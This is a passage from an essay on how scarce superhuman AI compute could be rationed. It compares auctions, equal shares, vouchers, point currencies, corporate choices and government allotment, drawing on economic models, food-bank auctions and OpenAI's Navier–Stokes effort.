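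Daly also argues that if intelligence stays scarce enough to auction, the wealthy will get more of it, and if it becomes truly abundant, there will be nothing left to auction. This overlooks mild shortages. If the price rises by a few cents at busy hours and people move less urgent jobs to the night, the auction is useful and wealth hardly matters. Daly is more convincing on the range of things that the essay calls access. Zuckerberg describes an agent that plans weekend baking and also hopes that people will use superintelligence to discover drugs. An auction that works well for recipes may work badly for drug discovery, where a single purchase can cost millions.

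The remaining premise is that the seller will not exploit its market power. "The lowest price possible" sensibly means the lowest price at which demand no longer exceeds supply, which is $30 million in the shared example. But a seller with a rough idea of the bids could set a minimum price of $40 million and collect $80 million instead of $60 million from the same two winners.

A seller without rivals may also have little reason to expand. If the developer could carry out three runs, the highest losing bid would be the malaria institute's $0.5 million, so an auction without a minimum price would bring in just $1.5 million. With a minimum of $30 million, the developer would earn $90 million from the hedge fund, the ministry and the drug company. If it then had room for a fourth run, it would leave the chips idle, because selling to the institute at $0.5 million would mean lowering the price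 for everyone. The institute's run could have been the most beneficial of all. A competitor with spare chips would sell to the institute at any price above its own costs.

Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) argues that the case for rationing by price is very strong in competitive industries, where a surge in demand brings more supply and prices rise only a little. In concentrated industries, the same surge mostly raises prices, which makes inequality more harmful. The harm also depends on the good, since society loses little when only the rich can afford designer handbags but a great deal when only they can afford food.

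AI computing is closer to the concentrated case. Goodman (2026) notes in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and that under Zuckerberg's plan the technology companies would decide how to allocate it. Meta would also compete with its own customers. The essay says that frontier developers must devote enough compute to self-improving AI systems to remain competitive, while committing "the significant majority" to people's own goals. If Meta kept one of the two runs in the shared example for itself, the other would sell for $40 million instead of $30 million.

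Zuckerberg offers some answers to worries about concentration. He favours having several frontier laboratories that check one another. Competition among them would restrain prices if their best systems were close substitutes. Meta's board is also to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, but this new role does not cover the auction. Goodman wants companies to disclose how much capacity they control, who receives it (including the owner), and on what terms. Bidders would need at least this information to check whether they were getting the lowest possible price.

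### When a price beats equal shares

Even with an honest seller, a price can do worse than giving everyone the same amount. In his 1977 paper *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when this happens. Supporters of markets say that prices direct scarce goods to the people who want them most, while equal rations give some people too much and others too little. Opponents reply that prices direct goods to people with money. Weitzman thought both were right and built a model to compare the two effects.

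In the model, the amount a person buys depends on need and on income. The ideal allocation is what people would buy if they all had the same income. Weitzman measures how far any other allocation is from the ideal by squaring the gap between what each person gets and what they would ideally get, then averaging over everyone. Equal shares miss the ideal because they don't vary with need, and selling at a price misses it because what people buy also depends on their income.

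Suppose the average user gets 40 million tokens, but half of users need 50 million and half need 30 million. Equal shares then miss each user's ideal by 10 million tokens, an average squared error of 100 (counting tokens in millions). With a price, purchases reflect need correctly, but rich users also buy more than their ideal amount and poor users buy less. If income shifts purchases by 4 million tokens, the average squared error is 16 and the price is better. If it shifts them by 15 million, the error is 225 and equal shares are better.

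Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a price over equal shares is

*V*(need) − *B*²*p*²*V*(λ)

where *V* means variance, a measure of how widely something varies across people. λ is what an extra dollar is worth to a person, which is higher for the poor. *B* measures how strongly purchases respond to price, and *p* is the price at which demand equals supply. When the result is positive, the price gets the good to those who need it more effectively. This happens when needs differ widely and incomes are fairly equal.

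One could use sales data to check whether a price is better than equal shares. A price is better if the variance in purchases among people with the same income is more than half the variance among all people. If the overall variance is 100, a variance of 70 within income groups favours a price and a variance of 30 favours equal shares.

With needs and incomes unchanged, a more severe shortage of AI raises the price, and Weitzman notes that a higher price makes equal rationing relatively more effective. Because the formula contains *p*², doubling the price makes the error due to income four times as large. A price may therefore be the better rule for everyday tokens that cost a few cents, but the worse one for the same tokens in a severe shortage.

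Weitzman's result has limits, several of which he states in the paper. The model assumes that need and income are unrelated and that supply is fixed. It also leaves out what happens to the money buyers pay, which Weitzman warns might be the most relevant consideration of all. The model requires a divisible good, so it applies to tokens but not to two indivisible runs. "Need" here means how much people want for themselves, so the hedge fund would count as very needy.

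### Redistributing money and leaving prices alone

Many economists would say that Weitzman's comparison leaves out the best option, which is for the government to give money to applicants who cannot afford a run and then ration runs by price. Kelman (1986), in *A Case for In-Kind Transfers*, says that one of the messages economists most often give to everyone else is that cash is better than goods and services. Garfinkel (1970), in *Is In-Kind Redistribution Efficient?*, gives the traditional reasoning that people who receive cash can do at least as well as people who receive its value in goods, and usually better.

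The argument is strong in the shared example. Suppose the developer sells the two runs for $60 million, and a government taxes away the whole sum and gives it to the malaria institute. The institute could win a run the next month by bidding more than $40 million. If it spent the money on clinical trials and mosquito nets instead, that would suggest it could do more good with $60 million than with a run, which an allocator would not have learned by giving it a run.

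Garfinkel points out that the traditional case ignores taxpayers' preferences. They may be willing to pay for a vaccine design but not for whatever else the institute might buy. A more basic problem is that the institute may get nothing. Weitzman writes that the necessary compensation "is practically never paid". The $60 million goes to the developer, and the auction doesn't require anyone to pass it on. The problem is worse for malaria because most of the people who would benefit from the vaccine live outside the country that could tax the developer.

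The case for redistributing money and leaving prices alone also faces a theoretical objection. It relies on a theorem that assumes, in effect, that the government knows whom to compensate. Dworczak argues in *Inequality and Market Design* that the theorem does not hold when the government lacks this information. Wealth, health and family circumstances are hard to observe, and people have reason to misreport them. A person's willingness to pay may then be useful evidence of how well off they are, and a government that cares about inequality can use it when designing a market.

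*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) shows that this can justify price controls, even though controls leave some willing buyers without the good. Dworczak's later article gives a simple version for indivisible goods. In it, each person has a welfare weight, the value society places on giving that person an extra dollar. The government cannot see the weights, but it knows how they vary on average with willingness to pay. Buyers' valuations are spread evenly, and the government returns all revenue in equal payments to everyone.

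Under these assumptions, a single price is best as long as no level of willingness to pay has an average weight more than twice the population average. The best price can differ from the production cost. Suppose people would pay between zero and $100 for a unit, and weights fall steadily from twice the average among those who would pay nothing to zero among those who would pay $100. If a unit costs $20 to produce, the best price is about $45. The extra $25 acts as a tax on buyers, who tend to be rich, and the government shares the proceeds among everyone.

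If weights at some level of willingness to pay rise above twice the average, it can be best to let buyers either pay a high price and be sure of getting the good, or pay a lower price and get it only some of the time. Those willing to pay most choose the high price, which helps fund the cheaper option. For the condition to hold, inequality must be great and willingness to pay must also indicate who is badly off, which it does poorly when people differ mainly in taste. Dworczak expects the link between willingness to pay and need to be strongest for expensive things that meet basic needs, such as housing and health care.

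This weakens the claim that prices should always be left alone, but it doesn't settle who should get the two runs. The simple model concerns people who want a good for themselves. A grant of money or a cheaper option could correct for a bidder's poverty, but neither would make the hedge fund's forecast more useful to society. Correcting for the fund's high bid would take another measure, such as a tax on the trading profits that motivate it.

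According to Dimand (2003), the economist James Tobin argued in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* for both cash payments to the poor, which would leave market prices alone, and equal distribution of the essentials of life outside the market. On that view, access to AI for an urgent diagnosis might be allocated outside the market, while access for a share forecast would still be sold.

Weitzman credits Tobin's 1970 article, *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, with stressing that the choice between prices and quotas can depend on how readily supply responds. New chip plants and power stations take years to build, so in the first months of a shortage even a very high price produces few extra runs, and holding the price down would reduce capacity only slightly. But if the developer and its investors expected low prices to last, they would have less reason to build the capacity that could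 end the shortage.

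## Equal shares and vouchers for compute

An auction shuts out the malaria institute partly because the institute has so little money. An allocator can give out claims on computing power instead of cash. Under equal shares, the allocator gives everyone the same amount of the available compute. A voucher lets its holder obtain compute, and the allocator may issue vouchers equally or give more to those in need. An artificial currency consists of points that people can use only to bid against one another for compute.

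Any of these schemes can allow or forbid resale. Holders who cannot resell their claims have to use the compute, give it away or let it lapse. Weitzman's finding that equal shares sometimes do better than a price applies only if people keep their shares, because resale turns equal shares into a market in which everyone starts out somewhat richer.

### Altman's slice and Frazier's floor

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floated "universal basic compute" on a podcast in 2024. TechSpot quotes him wondering whether everybody might get a share of the compute behind a future model, GPT-7, instead of a basic income in cash. People could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

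Altman put numbers on the idea in an interview with the comedian Theo Von, This Past Weekend's *#599* (July 2025). He imagined the world producing 20 quintillion tokens a year (a quintillion is a billion billion), a total he made up for illustration. The ordinary market would get 12 quintillion, and 8 billion people would share the other 8 quintillion equally, free to sell or pool their tokens. Altman said each person would get a trillion tokens, but the division gives a billion. He called the idea crazy and possibly bad.

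Since then Altman has become less attached to compute. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes a 2026 remark in which he favours "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 moves further from the original idea. It argues that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", so long as people have useful and affordable AI (the passage is reproduced in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). The paper also proposes a public wealth fund that would give citizens a financial stake in AI's growth. Such a policy might spread the gains widely, but somebody would still have to decide who gets to run the most powerful models while compute is scarce.

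Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes a more detailed plan. *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) calls for a federal "token floor" for every American. Congress would set up an AI Access Fund, the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified AI providers, and each person would get a monthly allocation. Frazier suggests funding this either through a charge on the revenue of frontier model providers above a certain size or by redirecting money from the Universal Service Fund, which already supports broadband access.

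People could spend their tokens with any certified provider. Frazier considers this rule essential because without it the policy would subsidize particular companies. The rule also underlies Frazier's objection that universal basic compute could leave one private company in control of everyone's share. Frazier objects to Zuckerberg's auction because an auction doesn't guarantee anyone anything.

The any-provider rule is difficult to apply in practice because tokens from different models are not worth the same. If the government promised everyone a million tokens, people would have an incentive to take them from the most expensive model. The government could instead set the allocation in dollars or publish exchange rates between models. Frazier leaves the size of the allocation open, but even $20 a month for about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $82 billion a year.

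A floor also differs from an equal share of all compute, since companies and rich individuals could still buy as much as they liked above it. The taqueria owner in Frazier's example could use AI to answer an eviction notice, which might save the business, but the landlord's lawyers could still use far more of it. In a shortage, the Treasury's purchases would leave less compute for others and raise the price for everyone buying above the floor.

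### What one person's share would buy

If the computing power that Epoch AI estimated would be available at the end of 2025 were divided equally among everyone on earth, each person would get between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month from an ordinary large model, depending on how much text comes with each request. The true total was higher because the estimate counts only the newest Nvidia chips, but a superhuman system might need much more compute per token.

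Altman's billion tokens a year would be 83 million a month, or 12 to 550 times Epoch AI's estimate. MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* also quotes his guess that one AI company might produce about 10 trillion tokens a day from its frontier models. That would give each of 8 billion people 1,250 tokens a day, or around a thousand words.

An equal share would be enough for many people and far too little for others. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, which by Epoch AI's reckoning would buy about 25 million output tokens from the same kind of model. That is between 3.6 and 167 people's monthly shares. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports Altman's statement that OpenAI's heaviest user got through about 100,000 tokens a month some six years earlier, and that the figure had since grown to about 100 billion. That is at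 least 14,000 people's monthly shares, though the count probably includes text the model read as well as text it wrote.

Equal division works worst when a task needs a whole run. The 130 billion output tokens behind the Navier–Stokes proof would use up the monthly shares of 19,000 to 870,000 people, even if an ordinary model could have done the work. In the shared example, each of the six applicants would get a third of a run, which is useless unless they combine their shares.

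### Pooling

If each person's share is worth $200, a $1 million run needs 5,000 people to contribute their full shares. The Navier–Stokes work, at $6.5 million, would need 32,500. In Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman says that running models on a single valuable problem may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and someday billions. A billion-dollar run would need 5 million contributors.

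Suppose the relatives of people with a rare disease want to pool their shares for a $1 million search for a treatment. They first have to find one another and agree on the question. Somebody must hold the shares and return them if the group falls short, because 4,000 shares would be too few to run the search. If shares expire every month, the group has only a few weeks to organise. It also needs rules about who owns the answer and what happens if the search fails. If the disease affects only 2,000 families, they may never reach the target, however badly they need the search.

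The published answer would help every patient, including those whose relatives gave nothing, so each family has a reason to keep its own share and hope others contribute. This temptation is weaker when holders cannot sell, because people with compute left over at the end of the month lose nothing by donating it, whereas resale would make every donor give up the market price of what they donate.

Pooling lets many people combine their shares behind a cause they choose, which neither the auction nor a committee allows. In the shared example, taxpayers with vouchers could support the budget watchdog, and the malaria institute could match the defence ministry's $40 million bid with $200 from each of 200,000 donors. Popular causes would benefit most. The mathematician, whose conjecture may interest a few hundred people, would probably still not get a run.

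### Why a single round of points ends in a tie

An allocator can avoid tiny shares by giving applicants points and auctioning whole runs for them. Suppose each of the six applicants gets 100 points for this month's two runs, and the points are worthless afterwards. An applicant that bids 60 and loses gains nothing from the 40 points it held back. All six therefore bid 100 and tie, and the allocator learns nothing about who needs a run most. If it had given some applicants more points than others, those applicants would win, so the allocator would have chosen the winners when it set the budgets.

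When people can save points, their bids better show how much they value each run. Suppose two laboratories compete for one run in January and one in February. The January run would produce a benefit of 9 for the first laboratory and 4 for the second, and the February run would produce 1 and 6. If each laboratory gets 100 new points a month and cannot save them, both bid all their points and tie each month. Tossing a coin to break the ties gives an average total benefit of 10. If each instead gets 100 points to last both months, the first can bid most of its points in January while the second saves most of its points for February. Each then wins the run it values more, and the total benefit is 15.

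A bid in points shows how much a run matters to the bidder compared with the bidder's other chances to spend, not whether it matters more than somebody else's run. If all six applicants in the shared example wanted a run every month and had equal budgets, each would win about one month in three, including the hedge fund. The average benefit would be 10.7 a month, about twice the 5 that the money auction produces but well below the best possible 18. Larger budgets for the institute and the drug company would raise the total, but to set them the allocator would need the benefit scores that an auction was supposed to make unnecessary.

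### Points at Harvard, at food banks and in UK research

Universities rationed computers this way long before AI was in demand. In *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968), the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described how users of Harvard's PDP-1 bid for hours in an invented currency called yen. More important projects had more yen. After using their time, users got their yen back for the next auction, so nobody could hoard yen or go broke. Bids still showed which hours users valued most, because yen committed to a popular afternoon could not also be bid on a quiet night. Sutherland reported that the auction avoided the regular swings in use that monthly allotments often cause. However, the paper is a designer's description of one machine, and it did not test whether the auction led to better research.

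The idea did not spread far. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that projects to allocate computing through markets reappear every few years without catching on.

The best evidence on artificial currency comes from food banks. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to 210 regional food banks, used to offer each one roughly the same number of pounds of food per poor person in its area. This rule achieved its aim of equal shares. But the charity supplied only about a quarter of what the food banks received and did not know what else they had, so it once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, whose warehouse was already full of them.

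In 2005 the charity replaced this rule with an auction in a currency called shares (Prendergast 2017, *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*). Food banks get shares in proportion to need and cannot trade them for money. Twice each weekday they submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the winner pays its own bid. Prendergast, one of the designers, wanted winners to pay the second-highest bid, which makes it safer for food banks to bid what the food is worth to them, but the food banks preferred a rule that was easier to understand. Every night the charity redistributes all the shares spent that day, again in proportion to need.

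Prices soon showed that the old system had missed large differences in how much food banks valued each food. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, which most food banks already had plenty of. Food banks with little food from other sources bought the cheap loads and ended up with 66% more of the less popular food than before and 10% more of the popular food. They got more of both because better-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent, which held prices down.

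The designers had worried most about small food banks and let them borrow shares. From 2008 to 2011, about 11% of winning bids used credit. The designers also set up a committee to hear complaints of unfairness, but no food bank had asked it to meet by the time Prendergast wrote. The Week's *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?* reports that 97% of food banks won at least one load in the first six months. The scheme was still running in late 2025, when a Missouri food bank paid 3,000 shares for a truck of snacks, according to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025).

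Food supply also rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year, though the auction probably caused only part of the increase. Food banks added about 12 million pounds a year by offering their own surplus for shares, and the charity had no comparison group that kept the old system. There is much stronger evidence, from 64,570 auctions, that food went to different places.

Prendergast gives two main reasons why the currency worked. A food bank that loses a bid today can expect something suitable soon, and food banks stay in the system for years, so saved shares keep their value. With about 50 loads a day for 210 food banks, each wins roughly one load every four working days. Large hospitals and universities might be in a similar position if there were hundreds of AI runs a month. But a family with one sick child would spend all its points on the first chance it had, as would everyone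 else facing a single decisive need. A shortage that lasted only a few months would create the same problem for institutions.

The food banks can also pool by bidding jointly for a truckload. Joint bids made up no more than 2% of winning bids and averaged three partners each, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to combine 5,000 shares. But five food banks used joint bids for half of their purchases, so pooling can become routine among a few partners who know one another.

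Researchers in Britain already receive computing time in credits, though usually without an auction. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with seven organisations that run or fund UK research computing. One of them, DiRAC, serves physicists and astronomers. Its reviewers award credits that expire every quarter, and it investigates large projects that use less than 80% of their allocation. Expiry discourages hoarding, but it also stops researchers from saving credits for the month when they most need the machine. It may also bring back the end-of-period rush that Sutherland's returning yen prevented. The American programme ACCESS lets researchers move credits between machines at exchange rates based on speed tests. Frazier's token floor would need similar exchange rates.

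Zachariadis and colleagues also simulated 500 computing jobs, each with a deadline and a scientific value. A planner given full information in advance finished every job on time and preserved 2,388 units of value. Three practical rules, including first come, first served, preserved only 1,552 to 1,612 units, even though they kept the machine busier. The data was artificial, and part of the gap is unavoidable because no one running a real system can know which jobs will arrive next week. The researchers suggest a currency as a subject for further research, but did not test one. Their reason is that the obvious alternative, asking people how urgent their work is, encourages them to exaggerate. Points that people can spend only once would discourage this.

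### Should holders be able to sell?

Suppose that each applicant in the shared example gets a voucher for a third of a run and may sell it. The hedge fund and the defence ministry each buy two more to make up a full run, at about $10 million a voucher, because at any lower price the drug company would try to buy as well. The two runs go to the same applicants as in the auction and produce the same benefit of 5. But the malaria institute, the watchdog, the mathematician and the drug company now receive $10 million each, whereas in the auction the developer received $60 million.

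This is a large gain for the poorer applicants. The mathematician had $10,000 to spend and now has a thousand times as much. If this happened every month, the institute could sell its voucher in each of the first three months and have $30.5 million. In the fourth month it could keep its own voucher and outbid the ministry for two more, at a little over $13.3 million each. Resale also helps people who have no use for superhuman AI, since someone who needs to pay the rent may reasonably prefer $200 in cash to $200 of compute.

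But when vouchers are meant to change which questions get answered, resale largely defeats the purpose. The hedge fund still gets its forecast, and the malaria vaccine is delayed by at least three months. Sellers also must decide before they know what they will need. A family that sells its compute in January may want it back after a diagnosis in June, when the price has doubled. Feeding America kept money out of its auction because it feared that a food bank's budget would otherwise depend on how well the food bank raised funds.

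A ban on selling vouchers is harder to enforce for AI than for food. A hedge fund can pay a voucher holder to submit its question and pass on the answer, without ever owning the voucher. Pooling makes enforcement harder still, because letting people donate compute to a cancer charity means allowing transfers, and the allocator cannot easily see whether someone was paid for them. Such deals are risky for 210 known organisations that depend on the food charity's goodwill, but they would be easy to hide among millions of individuals.

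Feeding America also found a compromise that would suit institutions, which is to let a food bank sell its surplus to another food bank, but only for shares. Similarly, a hospital that didn't need its run this month could sell it for points and bid more next month, without a hedge fund's money entering the system. This does nothing for someone who needs rent money, so it fits large runs among known institutions better than universal shares of everyday tokens. The case for letting people sell those small shares for cash is strong, because a few million ordinary tokens have very little effect on which great questions get answered, and the cash may matter a good deal to the seller.

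## Allocation by companies, governments and expert panels

In allocation by decision, a person or group reads the requests and approves the ones they think should go ahead. Prices, shares and points instead rely on applicants to show how much they want a run.

The developer's executives, public officials or a panel of experts could decide who gets access to superhuman AI. Executives already control the chips and can use them as they like unless a law or contract prevents it. Officials can give orders to several developers at once, and in a democracy they answer to voters. A panel judges the merit of each request, usually for a chip owner who has agreed to follow its advice. These arrangements overlap, since a ministry can appoint a panel and a company can let one allocate part of its capacity.

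### The week OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's proof of September 2026 is the clearest case so far of a company directing a huge amount of computing power at one question. The company had begun training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Axios reported that Sam Altman later admitted OpenAI had started its effort because of rumours about Anthropic's models, saying "We were curious if ours could do it too."

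OpenAI says it tried every open Millennium problem before concentrating on Navier–Stokes. Some groups of agents tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. When the agents unexpectedly answered the easier question about fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations), the company gave them that solution to build on. It also passed useful ideas between groups and moved the agents to a better-trained version of the model when one became available. The agents finished the proof on 5 September, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into a form that a computer could check.

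Willison priced the week's work at $15 million. About $6.5 million of that was for the 10,000 agents that worked on the proof, and the rest was for Euler and the other problems.

OpenAI began the effort because of a rumour that a rival had succeeded, and it assigned most of the agents where it saw a chance of a quick result. It also wanted to test its model and show the world how fast AI was progressing. None of these reasons depends on how much anyone needed the answer.

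The choice may still have been a good one. OpenAI published the proof, so every mathematician can use it, and said it did not intend to claim the prize. The people watching the agents were also the first to see that the Euler result had made Navier–Stokes more promising, and they could act on it within hours, whereas a committee that met twice a year would have missed the chance. But the same compute could have answered a great many smaller questions. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced a large batch of results on 6 October, puts the average compute used per result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version the company sells to subscribers.

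### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. With help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, they had shown that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed "a worried Belgian researcher", reports that Buckmaster credits the underlying ideas to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The pair also believed they had a result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but had not finished checking it.

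OpenAI contacted them on 6 September, after completing its proof, and offered a joint announcement. Buckmaster instead published a statement the night before OpenAI's release. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI already had a team on the problem but turned to the role of outside forces only after hearing about the pair's work. Buckmaster also asked whether private material from Codex had played a part, and alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pushed to have Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

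Bubeck denied the rumours about where the proof came from. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed the pair's user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It recognised that the pair were first with their version of the Euler result.

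The accounts of the methods don't quite agree. Altman wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different. Scientific American reported that Bubeck said OpenAI's Euler proof used quite different means, but it also reported that OpenAI's solution to the full problem followed a method similar to the pair's. That similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both sides could read the earlier work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

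Whoever is right about the credit, the dispute raises a question for rationing. Axios asked what happens when a company that sells research tools to scientists can also use far greater resources to compete with them. If OpenAI heard that a rival was close to a proof, it could assign 10,000 agents to the problem, whereas a university mathematician could work longer hours.

Such a race also risks some waste. If other people are about to answer a question, a run that answers it a month sooner produces mostly what Hirshleifer called foreknowledge. OpenAI's effort produced more than that, because the pair had not solved the full problem. But when the company went ahead, it wrongly believed that they had.

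### An advisory group with no say over the problems

The open statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* warned that using open problems to measure new AI systems could cause harm. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it, according to Hairer (2026) in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*.

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members, who include Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid and promise to publish their recommendations. Their first task was to advise on the release of many further results. OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes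 proof had by then resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems.

AGMAI, the group of mathematicians advising OpenAI, has no say over which problems the company tackles. It states that it has no decision-making power at any company. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики*, reports that the group cannot slow down or redirect OpenAI's mathematical research, and that OpenAI will not consult it on how fast to advance. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков*, OpenAI wants the group's help with judging how significant a result is, preparing it for publication and meeting academic standards. Members may also give unsolicited advice and criticise the company in public, so they could urge it to leave certain problems to people, but OpenAI would not have to follow that advice.

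Hairer accepts this, and expects AI companies to present whatever the group says in a way that suits them, but argues that mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better can hardly complain about the results. In a reply to the post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that the companies lacked advice, since they could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards.

For the October release, OpenAI drew on the group's recommendations, set rules for revising and citing the papers, and published figures on how many problems the model had attempted. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described another experiment, in which outside experts advised on how to release three new discoveries and organised groups to understand them. Mathematicians have thus gained some influence over how OpenAI publishes its answers. OpenAI has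 also promised free ChatGPT access to 100,000 scientists and mathematicians, but they still cannot decide which questions get 10,000 agents.

### Google's cap on Meta and the closure of Sora

Companies decide how much computing power each customer gets. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a June Financial Times report that Google had capped Meta's use of Gemini because it could not supply as much as Meta wanted. Meta had been using Gemini to remove scams and harmful content. It told staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved some of the work to its own model, Muse Spark.

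Google competes with Meta in both advertising and AI, so it had a reason to limit Meta's access. But the cap may have been due to a shortage. It affected several other customers, and Google was so short of capacity that it had agreed to pay SpaceX hundreds of millions of dollars for more. Meta may have been hit hardest because it wanted so much. Google and Meta declined to comment, and Google has no duty to disclose its caps or treat rivals equally, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

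OpenAI made a more drastic choice in spring 2026, when it announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app. One reason was that it wanted the compute for coding and business products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Tokens processed through OpenAI's developer interface had risen from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company was making difficult decisions about which projects to shelve.

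OpenAI could have kept Sora open at a much higher price and let users decide whether video was worth the computing power. The Decoder suggests that AI companies hesitate to do this because they are competing for users, who could switch to a rival after a large price rise. Closing one product upsets only the people who used it. Companies may therefore choose for themselves which products get computing power, even when they could ration it by price.

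Suppose the developer in the shared example chooses this way. It gives one run to the mathematician, because a famous proof makes good publicity, and the other to the drug company, its largest customer for ordinary services. The total benefit is 3 + 8 = 11, more than twice the auction's 5. But the developer collects at most $30 million instead of the auction's $60 million, so it will make this choice only if it expects the publicity and the customer's loyalty to make up the difference.

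The benefit of 11 is also partly luck, because the developer chose the drug company for being its largest customer, without considering how much the company's compound would help patients. If the hedge fund had been the largest customer, the same policy would have yielded 1 + 3 = 4, the lowest total that any pair can produce.

### How the United States rationed metal in wartime

The US government rationed industrial capacity on a far larger scale early in the Second World War by giving orders priority ratings. A steel mill had to fill higher-rated orders first. However, the ratings did not limit how much anyone could order, and military agencies gave the top ratings to more work than the mills could do. Officials created new ratings above the old ones, but agencies soon overused those too. The ratings also did not coordinate supplies of different metals, so a shipyard could get its steel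 on time and then wait months for copper.

In November 1942 the War Production Board, which directed the wartime economy, announced a replacement called the Controlled Materials Plan, which was fully in force by July 1943. It covered steel, copper and aluminium, which went into almost every weapon. Each quarter, claimant agencies such as the army, the navy and the office that represented civilian needs calculated from their production plans how much of each metal they would require. The board cut these claims to fit expected output. Each agency then divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed parts of it on to their suppliers. A firm that ordered metal had to quote an allotment number, so that the order counted against the agency's allotment.

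The main improvement was that total allotments could not exceed what the mills could produce. In 1942 Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, economists at the board, had warned that the armed services were planning more than the country could make. Historians generally regard the plan as the most successful of the wartime controls on materials. However, much of the expansion in American arms production came before July 1943, so the plan was not responsible for all of it.

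A government could copy the procedure for AI. Ministries of defence, health and energy would claim runs, a central office would cut the claims to fit the developers' capacity, and developers would accept large jobs only with an allotment number. Ministries would have difficulty with the first step, calculating their needs. An engineer could work out from a ship's plans how much steel it would take, but nobody could have worked out on 1 September how much more computing Navier–Stokes would take than the Euler question. Each ministry would have to guess, and would have a reason to guess high.

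American law still uses the simpler system of ratings. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, lets the government require companies to fill certain orders first. Its rules now have only two ratings, with the higher one for the most urgent programmes, which makes it harder for agencies to inflate ratings as they did in the early 1940s.

### Should officials choose?

Officials have the best claim to allocate runs when most of an answer's benefit would go to people who do not bid for it, such as the taxpayers and malaria patients in the shared example. A government can act for these people without finding out what each of them would pay. In an emergency, such as the first week of an epidemic, it can also take runs away from every other use at all developers at once. Unlike a company's executives, officials may have to defend their choice in court, before a legislature or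 at an election.

This argument is strongest in wartime, because nearly everyone accepts the same overriding aim and the government is the main customer anyway. In peacetime people disagree about the aim, so an official who ranks medicine above mathematics is making a political decision as well as an administrative one.

Even officials who agree on the aim may not know enough to pursue it. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances and is scattered among people who could never report all of it to a central office. A chemist may know that a compound failed for a reason the AI could now get around. The chemist's company can use this knowledge when it decides how much to bid, but an official sees only applications, and every applicant describes its idea as promising.

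Lobbying is another cost. Anne Krueger estimated in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) that the licences, credit and other privileges that Indian officials controlled in 1964 were worth 7.3% of the country's national income. Firms will spend heavily to win something so valuable, and most of that spending produces nothing. If three applicants each spent $10 million on lobbying for the same run, they would together spend as much as the drug company would have paid for one, and only one would get it.

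Officials also have interests of their own. The officials who made the government's spending plans would decide whether the budget watchdog gets a run to check those plans. The Trump administration had a similar conflict when it objected to a wider release of Mythos Preview, reportedly in part because new customers might hinder the government's own use of the model.

Suppose the government in the shared example publishes a list of priorities with defence first and domestic industry second. The ministry and the drug company get the runs, and the total benefit is 4 + 8 = 12. The malaria institute gets none, mainly because most of the people a vaccine would help live in other countries.

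The officials might reply that 12 is the wrong total. They might value the ministry's run at 9 because it makes their own citizens safer, and count benefits abroad at half weight, which would give the institute a score of about 5. The ministry and the drug company would then be the best pair, with 17 points. The officials have made no mistake by their own standard, and better information about the six projects would not change their minds.

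### How astronomers share a telescope

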